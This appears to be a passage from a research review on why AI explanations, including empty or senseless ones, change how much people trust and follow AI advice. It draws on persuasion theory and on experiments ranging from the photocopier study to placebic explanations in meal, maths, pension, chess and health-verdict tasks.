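Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested a different sort of explanation, which told people why an automated aid might make mistakes. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. The aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who had been given this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

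This explanation was about the aid in general, whereas the highlights and rationales in the AI experiments gave reasons for particular verdicts. It seems to have made the aid's mistakes easier to excuse, though it might have been expected to make people more careful. Someone who knows that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers, for example, could check for shadows before accepting its verdict.

Human advisers' reputations are similarly fragile. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Explaining the aid's errors may have protected its reputation. That helps if people would otherwise abandon a reliable aid, but does harm if the aid is poor.

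### How close the precedent is

Dzindolet and colleagues come closest to the later AI experiments, because they could compare people's reliance on the aid with how reliable it was. Tzioti could not do this, because a made-up potato chip launch has no correct answer. Ye and Johnson measured changes in the auditors' beliefs. Gönül and colleagues measured how closely students kept to the program's forecasts, and expected them to depart less from the forecasts when the explanations were more persuasive. These experiments are good evidence that reasons can make advice more influential, but much weaker evidence that reasons make people accept more wrong advice, because the extra advice people accepted could have been mainly good advice that they would otherwise have rejected.

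In Yaniv's experiment, judges gave too little weight to advice from another student with no special knowledge. Reasons that increased this weight would probably have made the judges more accurate on average, unlike the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

People don't treat a computer's advice exactly like a person's. Önkal and colleagues found that people gave the same stock price forecast less weight when it was labeled as coming from a statistical model than from a human expert. According to Gönül and colleagues, Wærn and Ramberg found that people trusted humans more on easy tasks but seemed to trust computers more on hard ones.

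Outside the laboratory, people often know their advisers. They may remember that a colleague's last three forecasts were wrong, and a senior manager's gut feeling draws on a career's worth of decisions. Yaniv identified advisers only by letters, so his judges knew about as little about them as online workers know about an unfamiliar AI. This makes his experiment more like the AI experiments than everyday advice is, but his advisers gave no reasons.

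People can also question a human adviser, and this may matter more than hearing the adviser's reasons. When Liberman and colleagues had pairs agree on a joint estimate, open-minded discussion improved the estimate more than having the partners justify their own estimates to each other. Most of the AI explanations in the experiments described so far gave a justification but no way to ask questions about it.

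## The theory that an explanation works as a sign of competence

In Tzioti's experiment, students gave more weight to advice that mentioned market research, although they saw none of the figures. Many researchers think that AI explanations work in a similar way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designers expect people to study each explanation and use it to spot faulty advice. They suggest that people instead form a general view of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of explanations can improve that view.

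The account has five steps:

1. Checking an explanation takes effort.
2. People often lack the motivation or the ability to check.
3. People who don't check judge advice by surface signs.
4. Having an explanation is one of these signs, or a competence cue.
5. People therefore accept more advice when it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation says.

In the Marvin trial, a worker who wants to check the highlighted sentence has to read the rest of the review and decide whether the sentence is typical of it. That is almost the whole task, and a correct answer earns five cents. A worker in a hurry may notice only that Marvin's label comes with a supporting sentence, assume the label has some basis, and accept it. Marvin's wrong labels come with highlights too, so this worker follows both correct and wrong advice more often than without the highlights.

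The first three steps come from research on persuasion. The claim that an explanation is a competence cue is newer and has two versions. The explanation might raise people's opinion of the AI in general, or only their confidence in the answer it accompanies. Both versions predict the same behaviour when every recommendation has an explanation. When only some do, the first version predicts that people will also follow the unexplained ones more often.

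### Two models of persuasion

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced contradictory results. An expert speaker, for example, persuaded people more than a non-expert in some experiments, equally in others, and less in a few. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out a theory to explain these differences. Elaboration here means thinking about a message's arguments and relating them to what one already knows. People are more likely to do this when they are motivated, for example because the topic affects them, and when they are able to, because they know something about it and nothing distracts them.

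People who are motivated and able to examine the arguments take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and their attitude depends on how good they find them. People who lack motivation or ability take the peripheral route and respond to a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and the more closely people examine the arguments, the less the cues should matter. Petty and Cacioppo also expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, resist opposing arguments better and predict behaviour better.

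The same message can work as an argument for one reader and as a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty may weigh the reasons if they deal with health, while a teenager who doesn't smoke may be impressed just by how many there are. By the same reasoning, an AI's explanation could persuade one reader by its content and another by its length.

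Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, proposed a similar theory, later called the heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing, people weigh a message's content. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". Rules save effort, but people who use them sometimes accept conclusions they would have rejected on closer inspection, or reject ones they would have accepted. In AI-assisted decisions, these errors are overreliance and underreliance. Chaiken expects people to weigh the content when it is important to be right and to use rules when it is not.

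In her first experiment, 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator argued, for example, that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. He praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two arguments or six. The students expected to discuss either his topic or a different one at a later session.

Students who expected to discuss the topic moved about 3.0 points towards his view on a 15-point scale after six arguments and 1.3 points after two. Whether he was likable made no significant difference to them. The other students moved 2.6 points when he was likable and 1.2 when he wasn't, and the number of arguments made no significant difference to them. Ten days later, the 2.6-point shift had fallen to about 1.7 points, while the opinions of students who had expected a discussion had hardly changed since.

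These results match the theory, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. When Chaiken tested directly whether expecting a discussion changed the effect of the arguments or of the speaker's likability, neither result was significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25). Her second experiment, with 80 students, produced a significant result of this kind. But it compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with one from a likable speaker, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of likability.

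As Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) explain in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, the two models differ mainly in how cues and arguments combine. In the elaboration likelihood model, their influence can overlap to some extent, but cues lose influence as arguments gain it. In the heuristic-systematic model, both can have their full influence at once. Arguments can override a cue, add to its effect, or seem better because of it. Someone who thinks that an AI is competent because it gives reasons might therefore read those reasons more charitably.

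Chaiken and her colleagues also came to think that people look harder for both cues and arguments when a decision matters to them. A patient facing surgery may study the surgeon's credentials as well as their reasoning. The two models therefore don't clearly agree on whether higher stakes would weaken a competence cue.

### The experiment on final exams

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, saw a problem with Chaiken's first experiment. A listener can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments can be a cue. So they used eight arguments every time and varied their quality.

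In their experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording, supposedly to rate its broadcast quality. The speaker argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things independently:

- Personal relevance. The university might make the change the following year, when it would affect the students, or in ten years.
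- Source. The speech was based on a report either by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, with a Princeton professor as chair, or by a class at a local high school.
- Quality of the arguments. The strong version used statistics and data, for example that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version used opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

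The table shows the students' attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where 0 is about average and higher scores are more favourable.

| When the change would come | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

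When the exam might affect the students, strong arguments raised the average score by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, while the expert source raised it by only 0.1. When it would not affect them, the arguments made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7. Unlike in Chaiken's first experiment, direct tests showed that personal relevance significantly changed the effects of both the arguments (p < 0.02) and the source (p < 0.05).

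Students remembered about as many arguments whether or not the exam would affect them, so those with nothing at stake had taken in the arguments but given little weight to their quality. Similarly, when an AI experiment makes sure participants read the explanation, as *More Isn't Always Better* does, they may still not judge whether it supports the answer.

The experiment is good evidence that people with little at stake rely on surface signs. But the sign was the reputation of the source, and every student heard eight arguments, so it can't show that having arguments is itself a sign. Chaiken's first experiment comes closer to testing this, and its result doesn't fit the competence-cue account well. If people who don't examine arguments are impressed by the number of them, six arguments should have persuaded the students with nothing at stake more than two did. The six arguments persuaded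 them slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The number of arguments had a larger effect on the students who expected a discussion.

### Fast and slow thinking

Many AI studies cite a more general theory of thinking, often associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It distinguishes System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate and takes effort. People seldom use System 2 because shortcuts work well in most daily decisions. Buçinca and colleagues use this theory to argue that people won't analyse every explanation.

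Petty and Cacioppo distinguish their two routes from automatic and controlled thinking, and from easy and effortful thinking. They describe a student who hasn't studied for a multiple-choice exam and reasons carefully that the last two answers were both "c", so this one is probably "b". This deliberate thought follows the peripheral route because none of it concerns the subject of the exam. Similarly, a worker might think hard about whether to trust a system that shows its reasons, yet never ask whether a particular reason supports a particular answer.

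The theories therefore make different predictions about slowing people down. If overreliance comes from fast thinking, anything that makes people deliberate should reduce it. In one design, Buçinca and colleagues made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. According to the persuasion models, a delay helps only if people use it to judge the case or the explanation, and know enough to do so. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the group that took longest to decide was no more accurate than the others.

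The persuasion models also predict that as people think harder about explanations, good ones become more persuasive and poor ones less. The general theory doesn't predict this because it doesn't specify which shortcuts people take. Experimenters can test the prediction by varying both the quality of the explanations and how much people think.

### Trust cues in AI systems

Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) applies these ideas most fully to AI. Their model, MATCH, starts with three qualities that make an AI worth trusting: its ability, the intentions behind it, and the soundness of how it reaches answers. Users can't observe these qualities directly and see only what the system displays, including its answers, information about how it works, and ways of interacting with it. Liao and Sundar call any part of this display that affects trust a trustworthiness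 cue. Users can examine a cue systematically or apply a rule of thumb to it.

They attribute overtrust in systems with explanations to the "explainability heuristic," the rule that an explainable system must be capable. They classify explanations mainly as information about the AI's process. A user who applies the rule therefore treats a display meant to show how the AI reached its answer as evidence of how often its answers are right.

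Other rules of thumb work in the same way. Some people assume that machines are more reliable than humans, and some take numbers as a sign of intelligence. The second rule may explain why workers in Lai and Tan's experiment followed the AI more often after reading that it was about 50% accurate. People also tend to think an AI is competent when it agrees with them, a rule that is reasonable for experts but risky for beginners.

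Liao and Sundar consider a cue warranted if the designers use it honestly, it relates to a quality that makes the AI trustworthy, and it leads the intended users to trust the AI about as much as it deserves. An accurate display of the words that most affected Marvin's label would meet the first two conditions, but it would fail the third if it made workers trust wrong labels.

The third condition depends on who the users are. Liao and Sundar imagine HealthChecker, an app that suggests diagnoses to patients and also sends them to the patients' doctors. A patient who knows little about medicine or AI is more likely to rely on rules of thumb, while a doctor can check an explanation against the symptoms. The same explanation could therefore mislead the patient and help the doctor.

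They also recommend cues that are expensive to produce, because dishonest companies would find these harder to fake. In 2022 they considered a user-friendly display of explanations more expensive than an accuracy figure. Language models have since made written rationales cheap to produce, and can write them as easily for wrong predictions as for right ones.

MATCH is a conceptual model that Liao and Sundar did not test in an experiment. They proposed the explainability heuristic to account for overtrust that other researchers had already observed, so those observations can't also confirm it.

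### What the account predicts

Several theories can explain why people follow wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation. People might take the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, or read it and find it convincing. It might also distract them from something odd about the case, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected happened to people who could see how a model priced apartments. These theories predict different results in four kinds of test.

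| Test | Competence cue | Convincing content | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with an empty one | People follow advice about as often as with a real one | The effect mostly disappears | The effect remains if the empty text takes up attention |
| Make people think harder or raise the stakes | The effect shrinks | The effect shrinks for poor explanations and may grow for good ones | The effect shrinks if people look harder at the case |
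| Test people who know the subject | The effect shrinks | The effect shrinks where they can see the flaws | The effect shrinks if they notice what is odd |
| Measure belief in the AI's competence | Belief rises and accounts for the extra following | Belief may rise, but only because the content seems good | Belief need not change |

An empty, or placebic, explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information about why the AI gave its answer or whether the answer is right. If empty explanations raise acceptance as much as real ones, the content of the real ones can't be responsible for the increase. If empty explanations raise acceptance but real ones raise it more, as with Lai and Tan's random and real shading, the presence of an explanation and its content may both contribute.

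The prediction about stakes is less certain, because higher stakes may also make people pay more attention to cues. Researchers can get a clearer answer by having people evaluate the explanation itself than by paying them more. The doctors' results in the skin-lesion experiment give some support to the prediction about knowledge, though the doctors did a different task from the untrained people.

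If explanations work as a sign of competence, they must strengthen people's belief that the AI is competent, people with a stronger belief must follow its advice more often, and explanations must have little further effect once experimenters account for this belief. The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues doesn't fit this well, because the highlights used as explanations changed how often people followed correct advice but hardly changed their average trust. The theory could still be right if a general question about trust doesn't measure belief in competence.

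A rise in perceived competence wouldn't settle the matter either, because people who weigh an argument and find it good also conclude that its author is competent. In the experiment on final exams, students rated how qualified the author of the speech was from 1 to 11. The average rating was 7.6 among those who heard strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard weak ones. Naming an expert source made a smaller difference, with averages of 6.8 with an expert source and 5.7 without. Higher perceived competence therefore supports the competence-cue account only if people did not get it from examining the content, which is why the test with empty explanations matters so much.

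### One route to persuasion

Kruglanski and Thompson think there is only one kind of persuasion, in which people treat both cues and arguments as evidence and apply a belief of the form "if this, then that". In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental expert, says that the government should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and accepts the conclusion because of the argument. Another believes that experts are right, and accepts it because of who Dr Smith is. *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change* (Kruglanski, 2020) presents arguments and cues side by side in this if-then form.

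If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, earlier experiments did not separate the type of evidence from how hard it was to use. In the experiment on final exams, students could learn the source from a short description but had to listen to eight developed arguments to judge their quality. Students with little motivation may have used the source because it was easier, and might have used a short, clear argument just as readily. Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller, which may differ in strength but work in the same way.

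Petty and Cacioppo had already accepted that people can reason in complex ways about cues. For them, the difference is whether the reasoning concerns the merits of the proposal. Kruglanski and Thompson consider this a difference in content, not in the process of persuasion, and report new data that fit their view. Fifteen commentaries followed, including responses from Petty's and Chaiken's groups, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999).

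The objection barely weakens the competence-cue account, because on the single-route view a person can still believe that systems that give reasons are usually right, and accept an answer on that basis without checking the reason. But it does change the remedy. Designers could make evidence about the particular case as easy to use as the cue, instead of getting people into a different mode of thinking. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, the red message that pointed out what was odd about the apartment did something like this.

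### Whether the models could fail

Critics suspect that the elaboration likelihood model can fit almost any result, which would leave it explaining almost nothing. In the model, one feature can play several roles. An attractive speaker can be a cue for people who aren't thinking much, an argument for people who are thinking hard about a beauty product, or a reason for people in between to pay closer attention. If explanations make people follow all advice more often, a researcher can call them cues. If explanations help only when the advice is correct, the researcher can call them arguments. If they do both, the researcher can say the participants were thinking a moderate amount.

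The definition of a strong argument raises a similar problem. Petty and Cacioppo call an argument strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) repeats O'Keefe's objection that if strong arguments failed to persuade people who were thinking hard, a researcher could conclude that the arguments weren't really strong and keep the model. Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues (2014), in *The elaboration likelihood model*, also ask for a better account of argument quality and question whether the model is still valid. Johnson and Eagly dispute how three research traditions have defined involvement, which is supposed to determine how hard people think.

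The review *Persuasion* partly explains the theory's flexibility. Researchers had begun with simple questions, such as whether experts are more persuasive than other people, and found inconsistent answers. This evidence had already refuted the idea that one feature always has the same effect, although a theory of that kind is easier to refute than a flexible one.

The charge also applies less to some experiments than to others. Petty and colleagues picked their strong and weak arguments by testing them on people before the experiment, and they predicted that personal relevance would increase the effect of the arguments and reduce the effect of the source. The results could have contradicted both predictions. AI researchers can protect themselves in the same way by asking separate participants, before the main experiment, to examine the explanations carefully and say whether each supports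 its answer. They can also commit to the claim that an explanation works as a cue for people who aren't checking.

### People who read carefully and are convinced

People might also follow wrong advice because they have read the explanation and found it persuasive. This is as consistent with the persuasion models as the competence-cue account is. In the experiment on final exams, only two groups favoured the exam significantly more than students who had heard no speech, and both had a personal stake and had heard strong arguments. Petty and Cacioppo point out that people who think hard about a message can still reach the wrong conclusion.

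The explanations in AI experiments are sometimes good enough to mislead a careful reader. A worker could closely read one of the arguments for a wrong answer to a law school question, fail to find the flaw and accept the answer. That worker would have used the explanation as designers hope, and the mistake would come from a lack of knowledge, not effort.

Many people may do something in between, such as checking only whether the main reasons make sense, as Zhang and colleagues suspected their participants did. These people use some of the content, so an empty explanation might not persuade them. But this check is a poor way to catch mistakes, because a wrong answer can come with plausible reasons.

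If readers are convinced by the content of an explanation, making them think harder about it could increase the influence of a well-written argument for a wrong answer. According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the resulting belief would also last longer. These readers need information that helps them see the flaw, such as the best argument for another answer or a fact that the explanation leaves out.

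## Explanations with no information in them

If people take any explanation as a sign of competence, an explanation with no information should persuade them almost as well as a real one. Psychologists tested a version of this idea in the 1970s by asking strangers for a favour at a photocopier.

### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had researchers approach 120 people at a library photocopier and ask to go first. The researcher had either five pages to copy, a small favour, or 20, a large one, and used one of three wordings:

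- No reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?"
- Real reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I'm in a rush?"

Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so having to make copies is no reason to go first. The table shows how many people agreed to let someone go ahead of them.

| Wording | Small favour | Large favour |
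|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour, but no better than giving no reason for the large one. Langer and colleagues think that people respond to the familiar form of a request without thinking about its meaning, unless agreeing would take some effort. The persuasion models similarly predict that people with more at stake will examine the content of a reason more closely. The evidence that any reason will do therefore comes only from the small favour.

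The finding also rests on very few people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, combines the two sizes of favour and finds that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The standard error is the typical size of chance error, and researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously. For the small favour alone, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 without it, a difference of 33 points. An exact test, which suits groups this small, gives p = 0.08. The evidence that the empty reason worked better for the small favour than for the large one is no firmer, because the difference in its effect was 33 points with a standard error of about 19.

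Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier request with other reasons. In her first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the researcher didn't want to wait than when the researcher claimed to feel really sick. People who responded only to the word "because" would have agreed equally often in both cases. Folkes did not reproduce the original result in two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, but her groups were also small, so she could easily have missed a real effect. Her first study still shows that people at a photocopier pay attention to the content of a reason, at least when it makes the request look selfish. The uninformative reason in the original study, having to make copies, gave people no grounds to refuse.

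Granting a favour also differs from accepting advice, because people who let a stranger go first aren't judging whether the stranger is right. They may just want to be polite to someone who has bothered to give a reason. Politeness matters less with a machine. According to Shymanski, Brue and Sen, Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people believed a human had given them, but not when they believed a machine had.

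### A salad and a maths exercise

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the photocopier idea to AI using a mock-up of a phone app that recommends meals to people who want to lose weight. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. After they typed in her details, the app recommended one dish for each meal, including a salad for lunch, and offered two alternatives to each.

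Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, which said, for example, that the app needed the mother's age and weight because the algorithm took them into account. The last ten read that the algorithm used these details to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and saw how certain the system was. Afterwards, everyone rated ten statements from 1 to 5.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
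|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The rise from two people to nine is too large to dismiss as chance, so the experiment suggests that an empty explanation can increase the trust people report. It can't show that empty and real explanations work equally well, because when four people out of ten choose the salad, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A real explanation might be far more persuasive than an empty one and still produce the same count. Eiband and colleagues did not test their results statistically because the groups were so small.

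Choosing the salad is the only evidence here of what people did rather than how they felt, and it comes from one decision per person. That choice wasn't clearly a mistake, because the mother preferred to avoid salad only if this didn't affect her weight loss too much.

The empty explanation may also have contained some information. It promised that people would get the best result with the recommended dish, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but the promise of a better result matters to someone weighing a diet against a dislike of salad. All four people who chose the salad after reading this text said they wanted the best result for the mother. Those who chose it after reading the real explanations mentioned the system's high certainty. So although the same number of people followed the advice with either kind of text, they may have been responding to different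 claims rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022) used a cleaner empty explanation. Their 37 participants, aged 13 to 18, did maths exercises on the learning website Wiski. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more, and the students could take one or choose their own from the full list. Twelve students saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need for the recommended exercise and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another 12 read only that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The other 13 saw no explanation.

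Students who got real explanations gave the site higher trust scores than students who got empty ones (p = 0.013) or none (p = 0.014). The scores combined questions about the site's competence, honesty and openness, and whether students would use it again. Students who got empty explanations did not trust the site measurably more than students who got none, and their typical rating of its competence was the lowest of the three groups.

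The students given empty explanations accepted more recommendations than those given no explanation (p = 0.039). This p-value comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. If the difference is real, it is hard to explain with the competence-cue account, because these students rated the site no higher.

Ooge and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The full list of exercises labelled each one by difficulty, and students who had no idea why the site had picked an exercise may have treated these labels as a kind of explanation. On this view, the lack of an explanation led students to turn away from the recommendations, and the empty explanation only prevented this. Of the students without explanations who commented usefully on the point, nearly all said they had not seen an explanation or had missed having one.

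Some students noticed that the empty text contained no information, while one trusted the algorithm because the site said the algorithm had made the recommendation. An average for the whole group does not show this difference.

### Satisfaction and learning

Designers often judge explanations by asking people whether they like them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether such ratings distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 Americans, in three groups of 63, to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming their state pension. Participants did ten practice problems, then ten test problems without help. After each practice answer, all three groups saw the best age, and two also saw an explanation. A typical empty explanation was that claiming at 70 brings the most money in the long run. The useful version added that a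 person who will live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than people who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025). Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed that the useful explanations taught people something and the empty ones didn't.

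Empty explanations also didn't satisfy people more than no explanation, although the researchers had expected them to. The group without explanations never saw the agent and so couldn't rate it. The only fair comparison is satisfaction with the practice section, where the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment with chess puzzles. When online workers made a wrong move in the practice puzzles, the agent recommended the best one. One group saw only the recommendation, another also read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Satisfaction did not differ measurably between the three groups. In the test, workers who had read useful explanations scored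 higher than those who had read empty ones (p = 0.02). This comparison leaves out 44% of the attempts at test puzzles, which the researchers judged incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes.

Workers with empty explanations scored higher than workers with none during practice, when they could copy the recommended move. The score rewarded few moves and little time, so people who took the advice at once would do well. The higher scores could mean that empty explanations made workers readier to follow the advice. But the rest of the screen blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared, which may just have drawn attention to the recommended move. Shymanski and colleagues did not record how often people followed the advice in either experiment.

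According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations strongly raised people's agreement with an AI's classifications compared with no explanation. This measure is closer to accepting advice than satisfaction is, though it has the limits of any overall agreement rate.

### Confidence and the length of the text

A much larger experiment used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges instead of people, so it doesn't settle the matter. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected 2,730 of the models' judgments of explanations for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They concluded that including text raised confidence, whatever its content.

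In the experiment that tested this, the models chose one of four ranges for how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the data and the factors behind the forecast. In some cases they also read an explanation of that forecast, and in others one that a language model had written for a different week.

| What the models read | Judgments | Correct | Average confidence |
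|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and the right explanation | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and another week's explanation | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in confidence are about a tenth of a point. The rise with the wrong week's text just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues with the same task, adding the right explanation did not measurably raise confidence (p = 0.62). An explanation for another week also still contains information, since it gives reasons that don't fit the case, and a careful reader could notice this. Lukassen and colleagues accept that their results are only an analogue of human behaviour and that they need to test people.

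Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations that came with a language model's answers. Koch (2026) reports in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that the 301 participants were more confident in the answers when the explanations were longer, but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If people act on this confidence, they will defer to the model.

Koch thinks people treat an explanation's length as a sign of expertise, which is consistent with Petty and Cacioppo's theory. Testing long explanations is more realistic than testing circular ones, since language models easily produce long explanations and seldom produce ones with no information. But longer explanations usually contain more information. Someone who read every line and found the extra detail convincing would also become more confident without getting better at spotting errors. To separate the two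 accounts, researchers would have to lengthen explanations with words that add nothing.

### Reasons that make no sense

An explanation can also fail to inform people by giving a plainly irrelevant reason. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI then gave a verdict on each statement, and participants rated the statement again. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

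One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw a poor explanation, which was vague, supported the opposite conclusion or was about the wrong subject, such as cats when the statement was about humans. The third group saw the verdict with a plausible argument for it, written by ChatGPT. The table shows the published results averaged over the ten statements.

| | Verdict only | Poor explanation | Plausible explanation |
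|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the AI's verdict | 57.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Changed sides | 24.3% | 24.9% | 35.2% |

The AI's verdict influenced people even without an explanation, and poor explanations added almost nothing to its effect. Compared with the verdict alone, they made a statistically significant difference to how many people moved towards the AI on only one of the ten statements, while plausible explanations did so on five.

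The results for wrong verdicts show the same order. The AI was wrong about five statements, and before people saw its view, a majority was right about three of them. After a bare verdict, the majority was still right about all three. After a poor explanation, the majority was wrong about one, and after a plausible explanation, it was wrong about all three. This is strong evidence that the content of an explanation matters, but three statements are too few to tell much about the size of the effect.

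The poor explanations did not deter people from following the AI, even though 29% of those who saw them later complained that its answers didn't match the questions. So people can notice that a reason is bad and still be influenced by the verdict, perhaps because they disregard the reason and treat the verdict as if it came without one.

Bad reasons can do more damage to people's opinion of the AI itself. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw parts of each picture marked as the AI's reason for the label. These were either features a person would use, such as the eyes, ears and snout, or parts that make no sense as a reason, such as background trees or a patch of fur. The labels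 were right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the rest.

The students then predicted whether the AI would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, students who had seen senseless reasons judged the AI to be less accurate than students who had seen no reasons did, although its record was the same for both groups. Sensible reasons did not make it seem more accurate than no reasons did.

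This is the most direct test here of whether explanations change people's belief in an AI's competence, and its results go against the simple competence-cue account. Adding an explanation didn't raise that belief, and the explanation's content could lower it. But the students had an unusually good chance to notice the content, because they could easily tell a cat from a dog and the researchers asked them to rate how well the marked areas explained each label. They also knew from the pictures whether each label was right, so they didn't need to judge the AI by its explanations. The experiment measured their opinion of the AI, not whether they would follow its advice.

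Lai and Tan's randomly shaded words, by contrast, did make workers follow the AI more often. The workers were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they could not tell which words should matter and took the random shading as a reason for the AI's answer. The students could tell that a marked patch of grass was no reason to call an animal a dog.

### How much of the claim survives

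The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. The table shows the effect of an empty or senseless explanation in each experiment, compared with no explanation.

| Experiment | What it measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Behaviour (granting a favour) | More agreement to a small favour, no change for a large one |
| Eiband and colleagues | Trust, and one choice of meal | Both higher |
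| Ooge and colleagues | Trust, and choice of exercises | Trust no higher, more recommendations accepted |
| Shymanski and colleagues, pensions | Satisfaction and test results | Neither measurably different |
| Shymanski and colleagues, chess | Satisfaction and puzzle scores | Satisfaction and test scores no higher, practice scores higher |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Confidence of language models | Slightly higher, not quite significant |
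| Sergeeva and colleagues | Change in belief | Almost none |
| Nourani and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Lower |

An empty reason can plausibly get people to accept more than no reason at all, but the evidence supports this only for small decisions. People given empty reasons were more willing to put a salad on a meal plan, take the next maths exercise and let a stranger copy five pages. Each result comes from a few dozen people and is near the edge of statistical significance, though it helps that all three point the same way. No experiment here tested an empty AI explanation where a mistake would have serious consequences. The closest evidence is Langer and colleagues' test of a large favour, in which the empty reason had no effect.

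The claim that an empty reason works as well as a real one has weaker support. Real explanations earned more trust from the students in Ooge and colleagues' study and taught people more about pensions and chess, and plausible arguments changed more minds about health than poor ones did. Empty and real reasons did equally well mainly in satisfaction ratings and in groups too small to show a difference. The content of a reason matters at least somewhat, because students thought less of an AI whose reasons made no sense to them.

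This pattern fits what Zhang and colleagues suspected, that their participants may have checked only whether the main reasons made sense. People who check only that would accept a circular explanation when little is at stake, but would reject one that pointed to a patch of grass.

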